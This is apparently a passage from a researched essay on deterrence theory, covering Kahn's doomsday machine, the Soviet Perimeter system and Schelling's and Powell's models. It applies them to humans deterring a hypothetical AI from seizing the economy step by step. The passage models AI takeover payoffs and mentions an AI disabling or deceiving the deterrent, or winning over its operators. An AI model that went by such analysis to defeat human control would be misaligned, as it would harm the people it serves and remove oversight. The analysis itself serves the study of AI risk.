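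Unlike someone strapped to the couch, someone who slept at home still has a decision to make at eight o'clock, which weakens the comparison. MacIntosh complains that the argument seems to infer that retaliation is rational from the fact that its being rational would be useful. He also reports an objection by Mark Vorobej, which uses Gauthier's own standard. The most useful disposition before an attack is to retaliate, but afterwards it is not to retaliate, because deterrence has already failed. An agent who always adopts the most useful disposition would therefore change it after the attack, and everyone could foresee this. MacIntosh's own solution is that the agent should rationally come to *want* to retaliate, which is similar to Kavka's re-education.

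Parfit objects with a story about two people on a desert island. You keep threatening to set off a bomb unless I obey you, and I can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, which I manage to do. Then, in a careless moment, you threaten to blow us both up unless I hand over a coconut. On Gauthier's early view, it is rational for me to refuse and die. Parfit finds this very hard to accept, and he thinks the natural conclusion is that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it.

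David Lewis's *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984) defends much the same position. Forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different actions, so one can be right and the other wrong. Lewis also points out that the puzzle rarely arises, because people don't need the intention if they can make retaliation automatic, inspire fear of uncontrolled rage, or leave it uncertain what will happen.

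By 1994 Gauthier had given up part of his view and held that carrying out a commitment is rational only if it leaves the agent better off than if she had never made it. A farmer who promises to help with her neighbour's harvest in return for help with her own passes this test, because exchanging help is better than harvesting alone. A farmer who threatens to let a shared lane fall to ruin unless her neighbour helps to maintain it fails the test if the neighbour refuses, since she would have done better to maintain the lane herself. A firm with a policy of punishing price cuts may pass even when it loses money in one price war, because the policy as a whole can still be profitable.

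Gauthier calls a threat apocalyptic if carrying it out would bring utter disaster on the person who made it. No policy of making such threats could bring enough benefit to outweigh that disaster, so a rational agent can't sincerely make one, however useful it would be. Threatening to wreck one's own economy looks like a clear case. People who expected poverty would get a payoff of 5 by carrying out the threat, and would have had 20 if they had never made it. If they expected the AI to kill them, they could rationally make the threat, but it would already be believable. Gauthier did more than any other philosopher to defend carrying out threats, but his argument doesn't help when a threat isn't already believable. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour think his original reasoning makes sense only if a commitment made beforehand guarantees the retaliation.

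### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, described an extreme version of such a guarantee in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. In a passage that *Air Force Magazine* abridged as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), he imagines a device whose only function is to destroy all human life. It sits thousands of feet underground, where an enemy cannot reach it, and a computer connects it to hundreds of sensors across the United States. If five nuclear bombs explode over the country, the computer sets off the device.

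Like the couch with the time lock, the machine removes the later choice. Nobody decides after an attack whether to retaliate, so it doesn't matter if they would prefer restraint. A Soviet leader who ordered an attack would be ordering his own death. Kahn wrote that, coding errors aside, the machine would seem to be the ideal deterrent against a direct attack.

Kahn wanted six things from a deterrent, according to the Hudson Institute, a research organisation he later helped found. His doomsday machine does well on five of them.

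| What Kahn wanted | How the doomsday machine does |
|---|---|
| Frightening | It would kill everyone on Earth. |
| Inexorable | It works by itself, and nobody can reach it or call it off. |
| Persuasive | An attacker who knows about it cannot hope that the defenders will lose their nerve. |
| Cheap | Kahn supposed a price of $10 billion, about a fifth of what the United States spent on defence in 1960. |
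| Non-accident-prone | Kahn thought it would keep accidents and miscalculations to a minimum. |
| Controllable | It leaves no room for human intervention or a final decision. |

The low price was plausible. *Time* magazine reported on an article by the physicist W. H. Clark, who said that both superpowers could already build bombs close to doomsday size and that such bombs were disturbingly simple and inexpensive.

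More surprisingly, Kahn lists fewer accidents and miscalculations among the machine's advantages. The magazine cut those words from its abridgement, but QuoteWise's *Herman Kahn* gives the full sentence. A terrifying and perfectly clear rule might make governments careful. But *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, an essay published by Air & Space Forces Magazine, argues that accidents don't cause wars by themselves but trigger decisions that do. Kahn's machine removes that decision, so nobody could judge that five explosions were a mistake.

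Kahn rejected the machine because, if deterrence failed, it would kill too many people and kill them too automatically. Giving the trigger to human leaders would not make it acceptable, because no country would spend billions to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world. He thought most decision-makers would rather come close to surrendering, or accept a large risk of surprise attack, than buy one. Kahn had once worried that describing the machine might prompt some colonel to write a formal requirement for it, but he found that practically everyone thought it unacceptable.

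The illustrative numbers show how much depends on the cost of failure. Suppose an AI would otherwise seize the economy and keep people poor, which is worth 20 to them, and let *q* be the chance that an automatic device deters it. A device that wrecks only the economy is worth

60*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 + 55*q*

to humans, which is more than 20 if *q* is above 27%. A device that kills everybody is worth 60*q* if death counts as 0, and *q* then has to exceed one third. But scoring death at 0 makes extinction only a little worse than life in the ruins. If extinction counts as −1,000 instead, *q* has to exceed 96%. A machine aimed at the economy therefore avoids the worst of Kahn's objection. It is still uncontrollable, and if the AI would have kept people comfortable, at 45, it is worth having only if it is at least 73% likely to deter.

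Kahn also gave a political reason why neither superpower would build a doomsday machine: both were fairly content with the status quo and had a great deal to lose. Humans who are getting 60 from trade with an AI are in the same position. The device would appeal to them more after many small losses had reduced that to about 20, but by then the AI might be able to stop them from building it.

Kahn's Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine was a variant meant to deter lesser offences as well. Its computer would monitor world affairs, and the United States would publish a detailed criminal code for the Soviet Union, with the end of the world as the penalty for any violation. Something like this would be needed to deter an AI from taking over an economy in small steps. Kahn objected that the Soviets would rush to build their own machine and publish a code first. Each code would probably begin by forbidding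 the other side to have a machine, which would make the two codes incompatible. An AI might likewise see building such a device as the most provocative thing humans could do, and act before they finished it.

Kahn thought governments might find a doomsday machine harder to accept than what he called a Homicide Pact Machine, under which each side would automatically destroy the other if deterrence failed. The pact has many of the same drawbacks. Its main advantage is that neither side is killed by its own equipment, which Kahn noticed matters to practical men. A device for wrecking one's own economy lacks that advantage, because voters would be paying for a machine aimed at their own power stations.

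### Why the machine has to be public

Stanley Kubrick borrowed Kahn's machine for his 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*. Daniel Ellsberg, Kahn's former colleague at RAND, retells the ending in a book excerpt published by WTTW. The Soviet leader has installed a doomsday machine but has not yet told the world. An American commander sends off his bombers without the president's permission, one of them drops its bomb, and the explosion sets off the machine. Dr. Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser, complains to the Soviet ambassador that a doomsday machine is pointless if nobody knows it exists.

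The same thing could happen with a secret device for wrecking the economy. An AI that hasn't heard of the device might put the chance that it exists at 10%. It would then expect a payoff of 91 from seizure and 40 from trade, so it seizes. The device goes off, leaving the AI with 10 and humans with 5, and the commitment has failed to deter the AI because the AI didn't know about it.

Announcing the machine isn't enough, because anyone can announce a machine that does not exist. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told Americans that his rockets would fly automatically if fighting broke out over Berlin, and they had only his word for it. An AI that gave such a claim an even chance of being true would still seize the economy. To raise its estimate past the two-thirds threshold, people would have to show, before the AI made its choice, that the device exists, that it works and that they cannot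 switch it off at the last minute.

But the more they show, the more they help an AI that wants to disable the device or deceive its sensors. Kahn could avoid this problem by imagining his machine buried so deep that an attacker would gain nothing from knowing its location. A mechanism for wrecking an economy would have to reach power stations and chip plants above ground, many of them run by software that an AI may understand better than their owners do. Its builders would therefore be tempted to keep it secret, even when secrecy would stop it from working as a deterrent. When the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a real system similar to Kahn's machine but less automatic, its military did not tell even the country's own arms negotiators, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009).

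## Perimeter, the Soviet dead-hand system

Soviet planners built Perimeter because they feared a decapitating strike, an American first strike that would kill Soviet leaders before they could order retaliation. Many missiles might survive in their silos, but nobody with the authority to fire them would be left.

### How the leaders became the weak point

In the late 1960s, a Soviet government commission settling a dispute between rival missile designers recommended that the country ride out a nuclear attack and then retaliate with missiles in hardened silos (Podvig, 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*). Planners rejected launching on warning, which means firing as soon as radars or satellites report incoming missiles, because Soviet radars could not detect an attack early enough to leave much time for a decision.

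In peacetime the missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If an attack seemed to be under way, the top political and military leaders would confer over a secure line and could send a preliminary command, which opened the channels for a launch order but did not order a launch. They would then wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before deciding whether to fire. Waiting guarded against launching on a false alarm, but it exposed the leaders to the incoming warheads.

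The wait became more dangerous in December 1983, when the United States installed accurate Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Soviet planners assumed they would have 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and impact, according to Nicholas Thompson's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009). The leaders were also frail. Konstantin Chernenko, who took over in 1984, spent most of his term in hospital, according to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*.

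Work on Perimeter began in 1974, but the system had problems. In 1984 the military handed it to Colonel Valery Yarynich, a communications specialist, and it went on combat duty in 1985. David Hoffman, who wrote *The Dead Hand*, a history of the arms race, gives this account in his obituary of Yarynich (West Hawaii Today, 2012).

### From activation to launch

Yarynich later described the system to Nicholas Thompson, whose article gives the fullest account of the sequence:

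1. In a crisis, a high official switches Perimeter on. Until then it lies mostly dormant.
2. Sensors look for the ground shock, radiation and air pressure that nuclear explosions on Soviet soil would produce.
3. If they register an explosion, the system tests whether any communication link to the war room of the General Staff, the military's highest body, still works. If a link works and no further signs of attack appear for a set time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, Perimeter shuts down, since someone who could order retaliation is presumably still alive.
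4. If every link is dead, the authority to launch passes straight to the people on duty in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
5. If they decide to retaliate, they launch command missiles, which carry radio transmitters. As these fly over the country, they broadcast launch orders to the nuclear missiles that have survived.

The bunkers were concrete spheres buried deep underground. The person in charge might be a minister sent there during the crisis or a 25-year-old junior officer. The command missiles had their own silos, built to withstand more than twice the pressure that ordinary silos could.

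The broadcast went directly to the missiles, so their local crews had nothing to do. Beudot reports that in earlier exercises, many officers who received a launch order called headquarters to check that it was genuine. Perimeter removed this weakness and cut the number of people who had to act to a handful.

### The test of November 1984

On 13 November 1984 a missile took off from Kapustin Yar, a test site in southern Russia. About forty minutes later a much larger one, an SS-18, left its silo in Kazakhstan. Western satellites recorded both launches, but Smith (2009) notes in *The Dead Hand* that they seemed unexceptional and people soon forgot them.

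Blair (1993) revealed in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that the General Staff, working from a mock war room in Leningrad, had sent an activating message to a radio station near Moscow. The station passed a launch order to the rocket at Kapustin Yar. The rocket took off and relayed the order from space to the SS-18, which then flew to a test range on the Kamchatka peninsula.

The test showed that a rocket could relay an order from a radio station to a distant silo. Observers could not tell from it whether a person or a machine would give that order in a war, because the two launches would have looked the same to a satellite in either case.

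### Who or what gives the order

Bruce Blair was a former American launch officer working at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute. His 1993 article described a system in which electronic devices detect nearby nuclear explosions and a break in contact with the General Staff, then compose and transmit the launch order, including unlock codes. A small team must be present, but only to carry out "certain mechanical procedures". The Independent reported at the time that other specialists thought this unlikely but by no means impossible. In a later passage quoted by Williams (2009) in *Doomsday Now*, Blair called the system semi-automatic.

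Yarynich insisted that the team had a choice. He told Nicholas Thompson that if there have been explosions and all communications are broken, the people in the bunker can launch, and he stressed the word "can". Hoffman reports that Yarynich was one of Blair's informants in the early 1990s, so the two may have been describing the same team and may have differed mainly over whether the crew's task counted as a decision. Hoffman and Nicholas Thompson also relied on Yarynich, and much of the later writing relies on them, so the later accounts do not confirm one another as strongly as their number suggests.

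Other Soviet insiders described the system to American interviewers around the end of the Cold War. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) collected the interviews for the Pentagon. One of them, *Interview with Colonel General* (Hines and Mishulovich, 1992), is with Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) presents several of the accounts together, and *Dead Hand Revealed* (Rijmenants, 2010) summarises Vitalii Kataev's. The witnesses disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever installed a trigger that needed no crew.

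| Witness | Position | Account of the fully automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin | Former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces | It exists and nobody has to push a button, but leaders would switch it on only in a crisis. |
| Kataev | Former senior adviser on defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee | It exists alongside a manual trigger and works only after leaders unblock it. |
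| Viktor Surikov | Missile engineer who said he and his staff designed it | His superiors approved it, but the chief of the General Staff rejected it, and it never came into being. |
| Andrian Danilevich | Former General Staff officer | The Soviets explored such systems, found them too dangerous and unreliable, and stopped work. |
| Yarynich | Colonel who worked on Perimeter | The high command rejected several automatic designs before 1985. |

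Surikov also said that Marshal Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, had rejected his design on the advice of Korobushin, the same general who had told the interviewers that the system existed. Surikov's testimony deserves particular weight, because an engineer has little reason to invent the rejection of his own design. Korobushin made his claim while explaining why an American plan for nuclear strikes would have been futile, so he may have exaggerated. But both interviews survive only as summaries based on notes, and either man could have misremembered.

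A document from the time supports Surikov. Podvig's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) quotes a 1985 document by Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's military industry department. Belyakov complained that not enough attention had been given to a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" that leaders would activate during a crisis. Perimeter went on duty that same year, and he would hardly have asked for a fully automatic system if the country already had one.

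Podvig concludes that the idea lacked support among the leadership and that the Soviet command system never operated in this mode. It is still unknown how much freedom the bunker crew had. Some of the confusion comes from the name "Dead Hand", which Surikov used for the automatic trigger alone but journalists use for the whole system. Podvig's 2006 article also distinguishes the Dead Hand from Perimeter. A witness who said the Dead Hand never existed and another who said Perimeter was on duty could therefore both have been right.

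The physical evidence for Perimeter is fairly good, since American intelligence tracked the 1984 launches and officials confirmed parts of what Blair's Russian informants told him. The evidence for what happens inside the bunker is much weaker, because accounts of the timers, the checks and the crew's right to refuse come only from a few people, most of whom spoke years later.

### A secret meant to calm its owners

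Yarynich told Hoffman that keeping Perimeter secret was utter stupidity, because the system could deter only an enemy who knew about it. Even George Shultz, secretary of state for most of Ronald Reagan's presidency, said he had never heard of it.

Belyakov's proposal included a note that the Soviet Union should notify the adversary about the system. Podvig presumes that the aim was to discourage a decapitating strike. One obstacle was the military's habit of secrecy, and another was the fear that the Americans would work out how to disable the system if they knew about it. Washington also might not have believed an announcement. Podvig points out that the Soviet Union's 1982 pledge not to use nuclear weapons first met considerable scepticism.

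Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Nicholas Thompson that the system's main purpose was to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who sees a possible attack on radar is tempted to fire at once, since he may be dead in ten minutes. With Perimeter, he can switch the system on and wait. Nothing happens if the signal turns out to be a flock of geese, and retaliation will follow a real attack even if he is dead. Zheleznyakov said the point was to cool down the "hotheads and extremists".

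Suppose, for example, that a leader thinks failing to avenge a real attack would be exactly as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake. If waiting means no retaliation, he should fire whenever he thinks the warning is more than 50% likely to be real. If Perimeter has a 90% chance of retaliating for him, a real attack has only a 10% chance of going unavenged if he waits, so he should fire only if he thinks the warning is more than 91% likely to be real.

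This would also explain part of the secrecy, because the Americans did not need to know about a device meant to restrain Soviet leaders. But a publicly known system could have restrained both sides, so this explanation is sufficient only when combined with the fear of sabotage or the military's habit of silence.

Other testimony partly supports the claim. Surikov said that the basic Soviet posture was to strike first in a crisis, because well-informed leaders did not trust their missiles and communications to work after an attack. If he was right, anything that raised their trust would have weakened the temptation to strike first. Korobushin, however, said that the main aim for the control systems was to launch as soon as American launches were detected. He said a decision could reach every launch site in 13 seconds, so leaders who had Perimeter could still fire in haste.

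It is also hard to find an occasion on which Perimeter calmed anyone. The best-known Soviet false alarm came in September 1983, before Perimeter was on duty, when satellites indicated that the United States had launched several missiles and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning to be false. The two men who described Perimeter as a restraint also had a motive to make a frightening machine seem benign. Their account of the intentions behind it is plausible, but no published Soviet document has confirmed it.

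The United States relied mainly on people to handle the same problem. From 1961 to 1990 it kept an aircraft in the air at all times whose crew could order a launch if the command centres on the ground were destroyed, and it told the Soviets it was doing so. According to Blair, it also authorised some military commanders to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

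### The ability to retaliate and the will to do it

Perimeter and its American counterparts were meant to preserve the ability to retaliate. Those who threaten to wreck their own economy may also lack the ability to do so, but the more serious problem is that they may be unwilling to, and working switches would not change that.

In the nuclear case, too, it was uncertain whether people would be willing to fire. A Soviet general recalled that during an exercise in 1972, Leonid Brezhnev trembled when he had to push a button and asked his defence minister whether it was definitely an exercise. Yarynich did not know what he himself would do in the bunker, and according to Beudot he wondered what the point of firing would be if half the globe had already been wiped out. Hoffman thought well-drilled crews would naturally go ahead.

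The Perimeter crew's cities would already have been burning, so they would have had little left to protect, and firing would not have made their own country much worse off. People deciding whether to wreck an economy after a seizure would still have working hospitals and heating. They would have a much stronger reason to refuse than the crew, and anyone who wants to prevent the threat from being carried out can keep giving them more.

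Suppose again that an AI sees an 80% chance that humans would try to wreck the economy and an 80% chance that they would succeed if they tried. If a system like Perimeter raised the chance of success to 95%, the threat's credibility would rise from 64% to 76%, past the two-thirds threshold. But if the AI saw only a 30% chance that humans would try, even a perfect system would raise credibility only to 30%.

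A protected ability to retaliate could still help people who are willing to use it. They could wait to see whether the AI kept its promises without losing the means to punish it, as Soviet leaders could wait to see whether a radar signal was real. The AI would then have a lasting reason to keep its promises. This requires a bunker that the AI cannot reach and a crew that it cannot win over in the meantime.

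To guarantee the will to retaliate as well as the means, the Soviets would have needed the automatic trigger that Surikov designed. The best evidence suggests that they rejected it. They left the last step to a human being even though their generals expected an American attack and their engineers had a design ready. This supports Kahn's guess that governments would find a doomsday machine unacceptable, though Belyakov's complaint shows that not every official did.

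### Perimeter today

Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was still modernising Perimeter and keeping it on alert. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergey Karakayev, told a Russian newspaper that it was on combat duty, according to The Blaze's *Unintended consequences Trump dispatches nuclear subs following radioactive engagement*. Outsiders know little about its current condition. Podvig has called it just another cog in the machine, while a RAND report lists a false indication of attack from the system as one of three main ways a nuclear war could start by accident. The report describes the system as able to launch without oversight or live orders from national leaders, but does not specify whether a bunker crew would still take part in the decision.

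Russia's wider rules may have changed too. Podvig notes that since 2020 its published nuclear doctrine has allowed a nuclear response to reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, and that a 2024 revision extended this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. A country that fires on warning has less need of a system that waits for explosions. But the wording may be meant to keep an attacker guessing, and Podvig thinks the basic Soviet procedures have probably survived.

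The system returned to the news in the summer of 2025. President Trump had given Russia ten days to end its war in Ukraine. Dmitry Medvedev, Russia's former president and now deputy chairman of its Security Council, criticised the ultimatum, and Trump told him to watch his words. Medvedev replied on social media with a reminder of how dangerous the Dead Hand could be, adding that it was "non-existent in nature". On 1 August Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "appropriate regions". RFE/RL reported that he did not say whether the submarines were nuclear-armed or only nuclear-powered.

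The Kremlin then played down the quarrel. Its spokesman called for caution and said that Putin's position was the definitive one, according to Meduza's *Kremlin spokesman says everyone should be extremely cautious with nuclear rhetoric* (2025). Lavikainen (2025), in *US nuclear signalling towards Russia*, judged the American move a useful signal against Russian nuclear coercion. Medvedev had invoked the system to add menace to an argument about Ukraine, and he received a counter-threat. Nobody was contemplating a nuclear attack, so the exchange is weak evidence on whether a dead hand deters one.

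### An American dead hand, and pledges to keep humans in control

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear strategy, proposed a US equivalent in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, an article on the website War on the Rocks. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were shrinking the time a president would have to respond to an attack. They suggested an AI-based system that would detect an attack and direct the response according to decisions made in advance. The next month Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would hesitate to add AI.

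Like Perimeter, the proposal addressed the ability to retaliate. Lowther and McGiffin worried that a president would run out of time to respond to an attack, not that he would choose to leave it unanswered. But their machine would have gone further than Perimeter as Yarynich described it, which waited for explosions and then handed the decision to a crew.

American policy has since moved the other way. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States that year. In November 2024, Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not join any of these statements.

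Other governments cannot easily check such a pledge, and the broadest wording allows a good deal of automation. Perimeter as Yarynich described it might satisfy the statement by Biden and Xi, since a person makes the final choice. The pledges would, however, rule out deterring an AI with a machine that fires nuclear warheads into the upper atmosphere, without a human decision, to burn out the power grid. They would still allow a machine that wrecks the grid without nuclear weapons.

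## Threats that leave something to chance

A doomsday machine goes off without any human decision once the line is crossed, whereas Perimeter apparently relied on a crew who might have refused to fire. Schelling described another way to make a mutually ruinous threat believable. The threatener creates a real risk of disaster that he cannot fully control, and lets the other side see this, rather than vowing to bring the disaster about.

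### The roped climbers

Suppose two climbers are roped together beside a crevasse, and each wants the other to give way in a quarrel. A threat to jump would be hard to believe, because jumping would kill them both. But one climber can move closer to the edge. *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* (Barash, 2020) describes him leaping up and down there or shuffling his feet wildly. The other climber may well give in to make him stop, because he might lose his balance or a gust of wind might catch him. To frighten her, he only has to accept some chance of dying.

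Schelling compares the brink of war to a slope that gets steeper towards the drop, with patches where nobody can tell how firm the ground is. If two climbers are roped together on this slope, one may fall despite his best efforts and drag the other down with him. Standing at a sharp cliff edge would not frighten the other climber, because he would know that his partner was safe unless he decided to jump.

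A doomsday machine does nothing until someone crosses a set line, and then destruction is certain. A threat that leaves something to chance creates only a risk of destruction, which the threatener can try to keep low enough to bear. If he threatens a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war and the enemy goes ahead anyway, he still has a nineteen-in-twenty chance of escaping it, so misjudging the enemy is less dangerous.

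Schelling's purest example is a black box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a war if a certain number comes up. The owner cannot stop it, and it keeps spinning until the other side does what the owner wants. A high probability of war would defeat the purpose here, because the box might start the war before the other side had time to comply. A box meant for deterrence would start spinning only after an offence, so a high probability would matter less.

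The threat also differs from a bluff. A government that says it may or may not retaliate keeps the choice for itself, and the enemy can guess what it would choose. Schelling's threatener does not know what will happen either, because the outcome depends on events he does not control. Defying this kind of threat without disaster does not discredit it, as it would a bluff. Someone who survives one round of Russian roulette has little reason to think the game is safe. An AI that takes over a port without disaster has learned little about the risk of taking over the power grid, though after many safe steps it might reasonably lower its estimate.

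### Where the risk comes from

Nobody can create such a risk just by announcing it. Schelling remarks that a government cannot tell an enemy that it was 2% ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7% ready today. It has to do something that makes everyone less sure of keeping control, such as sending troops, putting forces on alert or bringing in a headstrong ally. A false alarm, a mechanical failure, a panicking officer or a misread manoeuvre could then start a war that neither government wanted. Even calm leaders are not fully predictable, because a hurried decision may depend on who is in the room and which studies are finished.

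A 2023 article by the political scientists Pauly and McDermott describes several examples from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's blockade raised the chance that somebody would open fire at sea. An American U-2 spy plane then strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to meet it carried nuclear-tipped missiles because of standard alert procedures. Soviet forces shot down another U-2 over Cuba without Moscow's permission. American radars, hastily turned to face south, were prone to false warnings of a missile attack.

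There is no comparable history of crises with an AI, but people could create similar risks. They could put grid crews on standby for a shutdown and give the switches to many operators, any of whom might panic. They could also remove AI systems from power stations and have out-of-practice staff run the stations by hand. Each measure would make an economic collapse more likely without anyone having to order one.

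Schelling's argument requires a risk that neither side can remove. The Soviet Union, for example, could not repair American radars or calm American pilots. An AI that already helped run the grid might be able to catch a failure before it spread, or persuade a nervous operator to go home, in which case only the humans would believe that events could slip out of control.

### Powell's contest of resolve

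Both climbers can make this threat, so the question is who will give way first. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, answers it with a model of a nuclear crisis that is more likely to get out of control the longer it lasts. Each side decides how far to let the risk rise before backing down. Powell defines a side's resolve as the greatest risk of disaster it would run to prevail.

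Let *w* be a side's payoff from prevailing, *s* its cost from submitting and *d* its cost from disaster. Running a risk *r* to prevail is at least as good as submitting if

*w*(1 − *r*) − *dr* ≥ −*s*.

The largest *r* that satisfies this is the side's resolve:

*R* = (*w* + *s*)/(*w* + *d*).

The AI's resolve is the difference between its payoffs from winning and submitting, divided by the difference between its payoffs from winning and disaster. In the illustrative game, the AI gets 100 if it wins, 40 if it submits and returns to trade, and 10 if disaster occurs. Its resolve is therefore 60/90, or two thirds, the same threshold that the probability of carrying out a plain threat has to exceed.

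Humans get a payoff of 60 if the AI returns to trade and 5 if the disaster happens. Their resolve, the highest risk of disaster they would accept rather than submit, depends on how they expect to live if they submit. It is 73% (40/55) if they expect poverty, with a payoff of 20, and 27% (15/55) if they expect comfort, with a payoff of 45.

In Powell's model, no crisis occurs when both sides know which of them is more resolute. The less resolute side knows it would eventually have to back down, so it gives way at the start to avoid the risk. On these numbers, an AI that meant to keep people poor would not begin a contest, because they would outlast it, while people would give way at the start to an AI that meant to keep them comfortable. The AI could give them less and still win by leaving them just over 23, which is enough to bring their resolve below its own. That is far less than the 60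 they get from trade, but much more than the 6 that would undo a plain threat to wreck the economy.

The model applies only if both sides think some outcome is worse than giving in and can take steps that make that outcome more likely. People who expect the AI to kill them do not meet the first condition, because they would rather live with a ruined economy than submit. They do not need to leave the outcome to chance, since they can credibly threaten to wreck the economy on purpose.

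A crisis can arise when the balance of resolve is unclear, because each side may hope to outlast the other. Powell likens this to an auction in which the sides bid risk instead of money. The higher bidder wins, but both sides run the level of risk at which the lower bidder quit. Neither side has to be eager or reckless, as each keeps deciding whether to hold on a little longer or give up.

The risks in this auction can be much smaller than the sides' resolve. In one of Powell's examples, each side thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10% or less. A side whose own resolve is 10% runs a risk of only about 1.5%. Bidding more would improve its chance of winning but not guarantee it, and would make disaster more likely.

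Humans and an AI could easily misjudge which side has more resolve. In the poverty case, resolve is 73% for humans and 67% for the AI, so a small error about the other side's payoffs could convince each that it would win. People have never observed how an AI behaves in such a contest. The AI could study centuries of human contests, which might help it predict when people would give way, though it would also know that people sometimes act in ways they did not expect themselves.

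### A seizure in ten risky steps

Powell's two sides compete for a single prize, but an AI might take the economy a piece at a time, as in the earlier example of the port and the grid. Suppose it does so in ten steps, each worth 6 to it, raising its payoff from 40 to 100. Suppose also that every step carries the same risk *r* of setting off a collapse that leaves it with a payoff of 10.

If the AI takes one step and stops, it gets 46 when nothing goes wrong and 10 when something does. That is better than staying at 40 if

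46(1 − *r*) + 10*r* > 40,

which means that *r* is below 6/36, or about 17%. People who want to stop even the first step therefore need a risk higher than that. Later steps are easier to deter, because the AI has more to lose. A risk just above 11% is enough to stop the fourth step, and about 7% stops the tenth.

At a risk of 12% per step, the AI's prospects are as follows.

| Steps taken before stopping | Payoff if nothing goes wrong | Total risk of ruin | Average payoff |
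|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0% | 40.0 |
| 1 | 46 | 12% | 41.7 |
| 2 | 52 | 23% | 42.5 |
| 3 | 58 | 32% | 42.7 |
| 4 | 64 | 40% | 42.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 72% | 35.1 |

Carrying out all ten steps is not worthwhile for the AI, since the average payoff is below the 40 it gets from trade. But the AI can stop early, and it does best by stopping after three steps. This gains it less than 3 on average, so even a small extra loss might deter it. If the AI is not deterred, it will run a 32% risk of ruin, and the threat will save most of the economy only if ruin does not occur.

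Humans run the same 32% risk. If the AI would end up keeping them poor, each step costs them 4. After the first step they have 56, and a 12% chance of falling to 5 lowers their expected payoff by about 6, more than the 4 they lost from the step. Once the AI has taken a step, they would therefore rather call off the risk, unless they need it to deter the next step. This is a smaller version of the credibility problem. To avoid it, the AI's step has to trigger the risk without anyone having to renew it.

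The 12% risk may still be worth accepting. With it, people average about 34, because either the AI stops after three steps or the economy collapses before then. Without it, the AI would take everything and leave them 20. But if the AI would have kept them comfortable, they average 39 with the risk and 45 without it.

The AI can also choose the size of its steps. If a step carries a 12% risk however large it is, the AI should seize everything in one step, which would be worth 89 on average. To discourage this, the risk has to grow with the size of the step. Schelling imagined a similar arrangement for the defence of Europe, in which a series of trip wires would each be attached to a chance mechanism, and the probability of war would rise as the enemy moved from one to the next.

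His one-in-twenty threat would fail badly in this game. At a risk of 5% per step, the AI would take all ten steps for an average payoff of 64, despite a 40% chance of ruining the economy. A risk of 0.6% would deter a government that valued nuclear war at −1,000 instead of 10 from taking even the first step. Small risks deter only when the possible loss is much larger than the gain, which isn't the case for an AI that risks only the prize.

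### Somebody usually has to choose

Pauly and McDermott object that an accident does not by itself start a nuclear war, because somebody must still decide to launch unless a doomsday machine is already in place. They redraw Schelling's slope as a cliff with ledges. A climber who slips lands on a lower ledge, perhaps injured, and can decide whether to climb back up or go further down, but jumping into the abyss is no more rational from there than from the top.

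Powell raised a similar difficulty in 1985, arguing that the threat relied on an irrational act so implausible that nothing was left to chance. Pauly and McDermott think such an act is quite plausible, because people under attack get angry, feel humiliated and want revenge. A leader who has full command of the weapons may still lose control of himself, or of a subordinate acting on his own emotions. Accidents matter because they provoke these emotions.

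Summarising their argument for a roundtable (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues 2023, *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*), Pauly and McDermott note that anger makes people accept more risk and expect to win, while fear makes them more cautious. Neither the other side nor the leader himself can be sure which emotion will prevail. In this account, uncertainty about his reaction creates the element of chance, as loose gravel does in Schelling's.

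Pretending to be out of control is hard. In 1969 President Nixon wanted North Vietnam to believe that he was so obsessed with communism that he might use nuclear weapons. He sent 18 bombers carrying them towards Soviet airspace, and they turned away at the last minute. A senior North Vietnamese diplomat later explained that his government had not been fooled, because Nixon was steadily withdrawing his troops and so had less and less to threaten it with. Pauly and McDermott suspect that Nixon, who drank heavily, had less control of himself than either he or the North Vietnamese believed.

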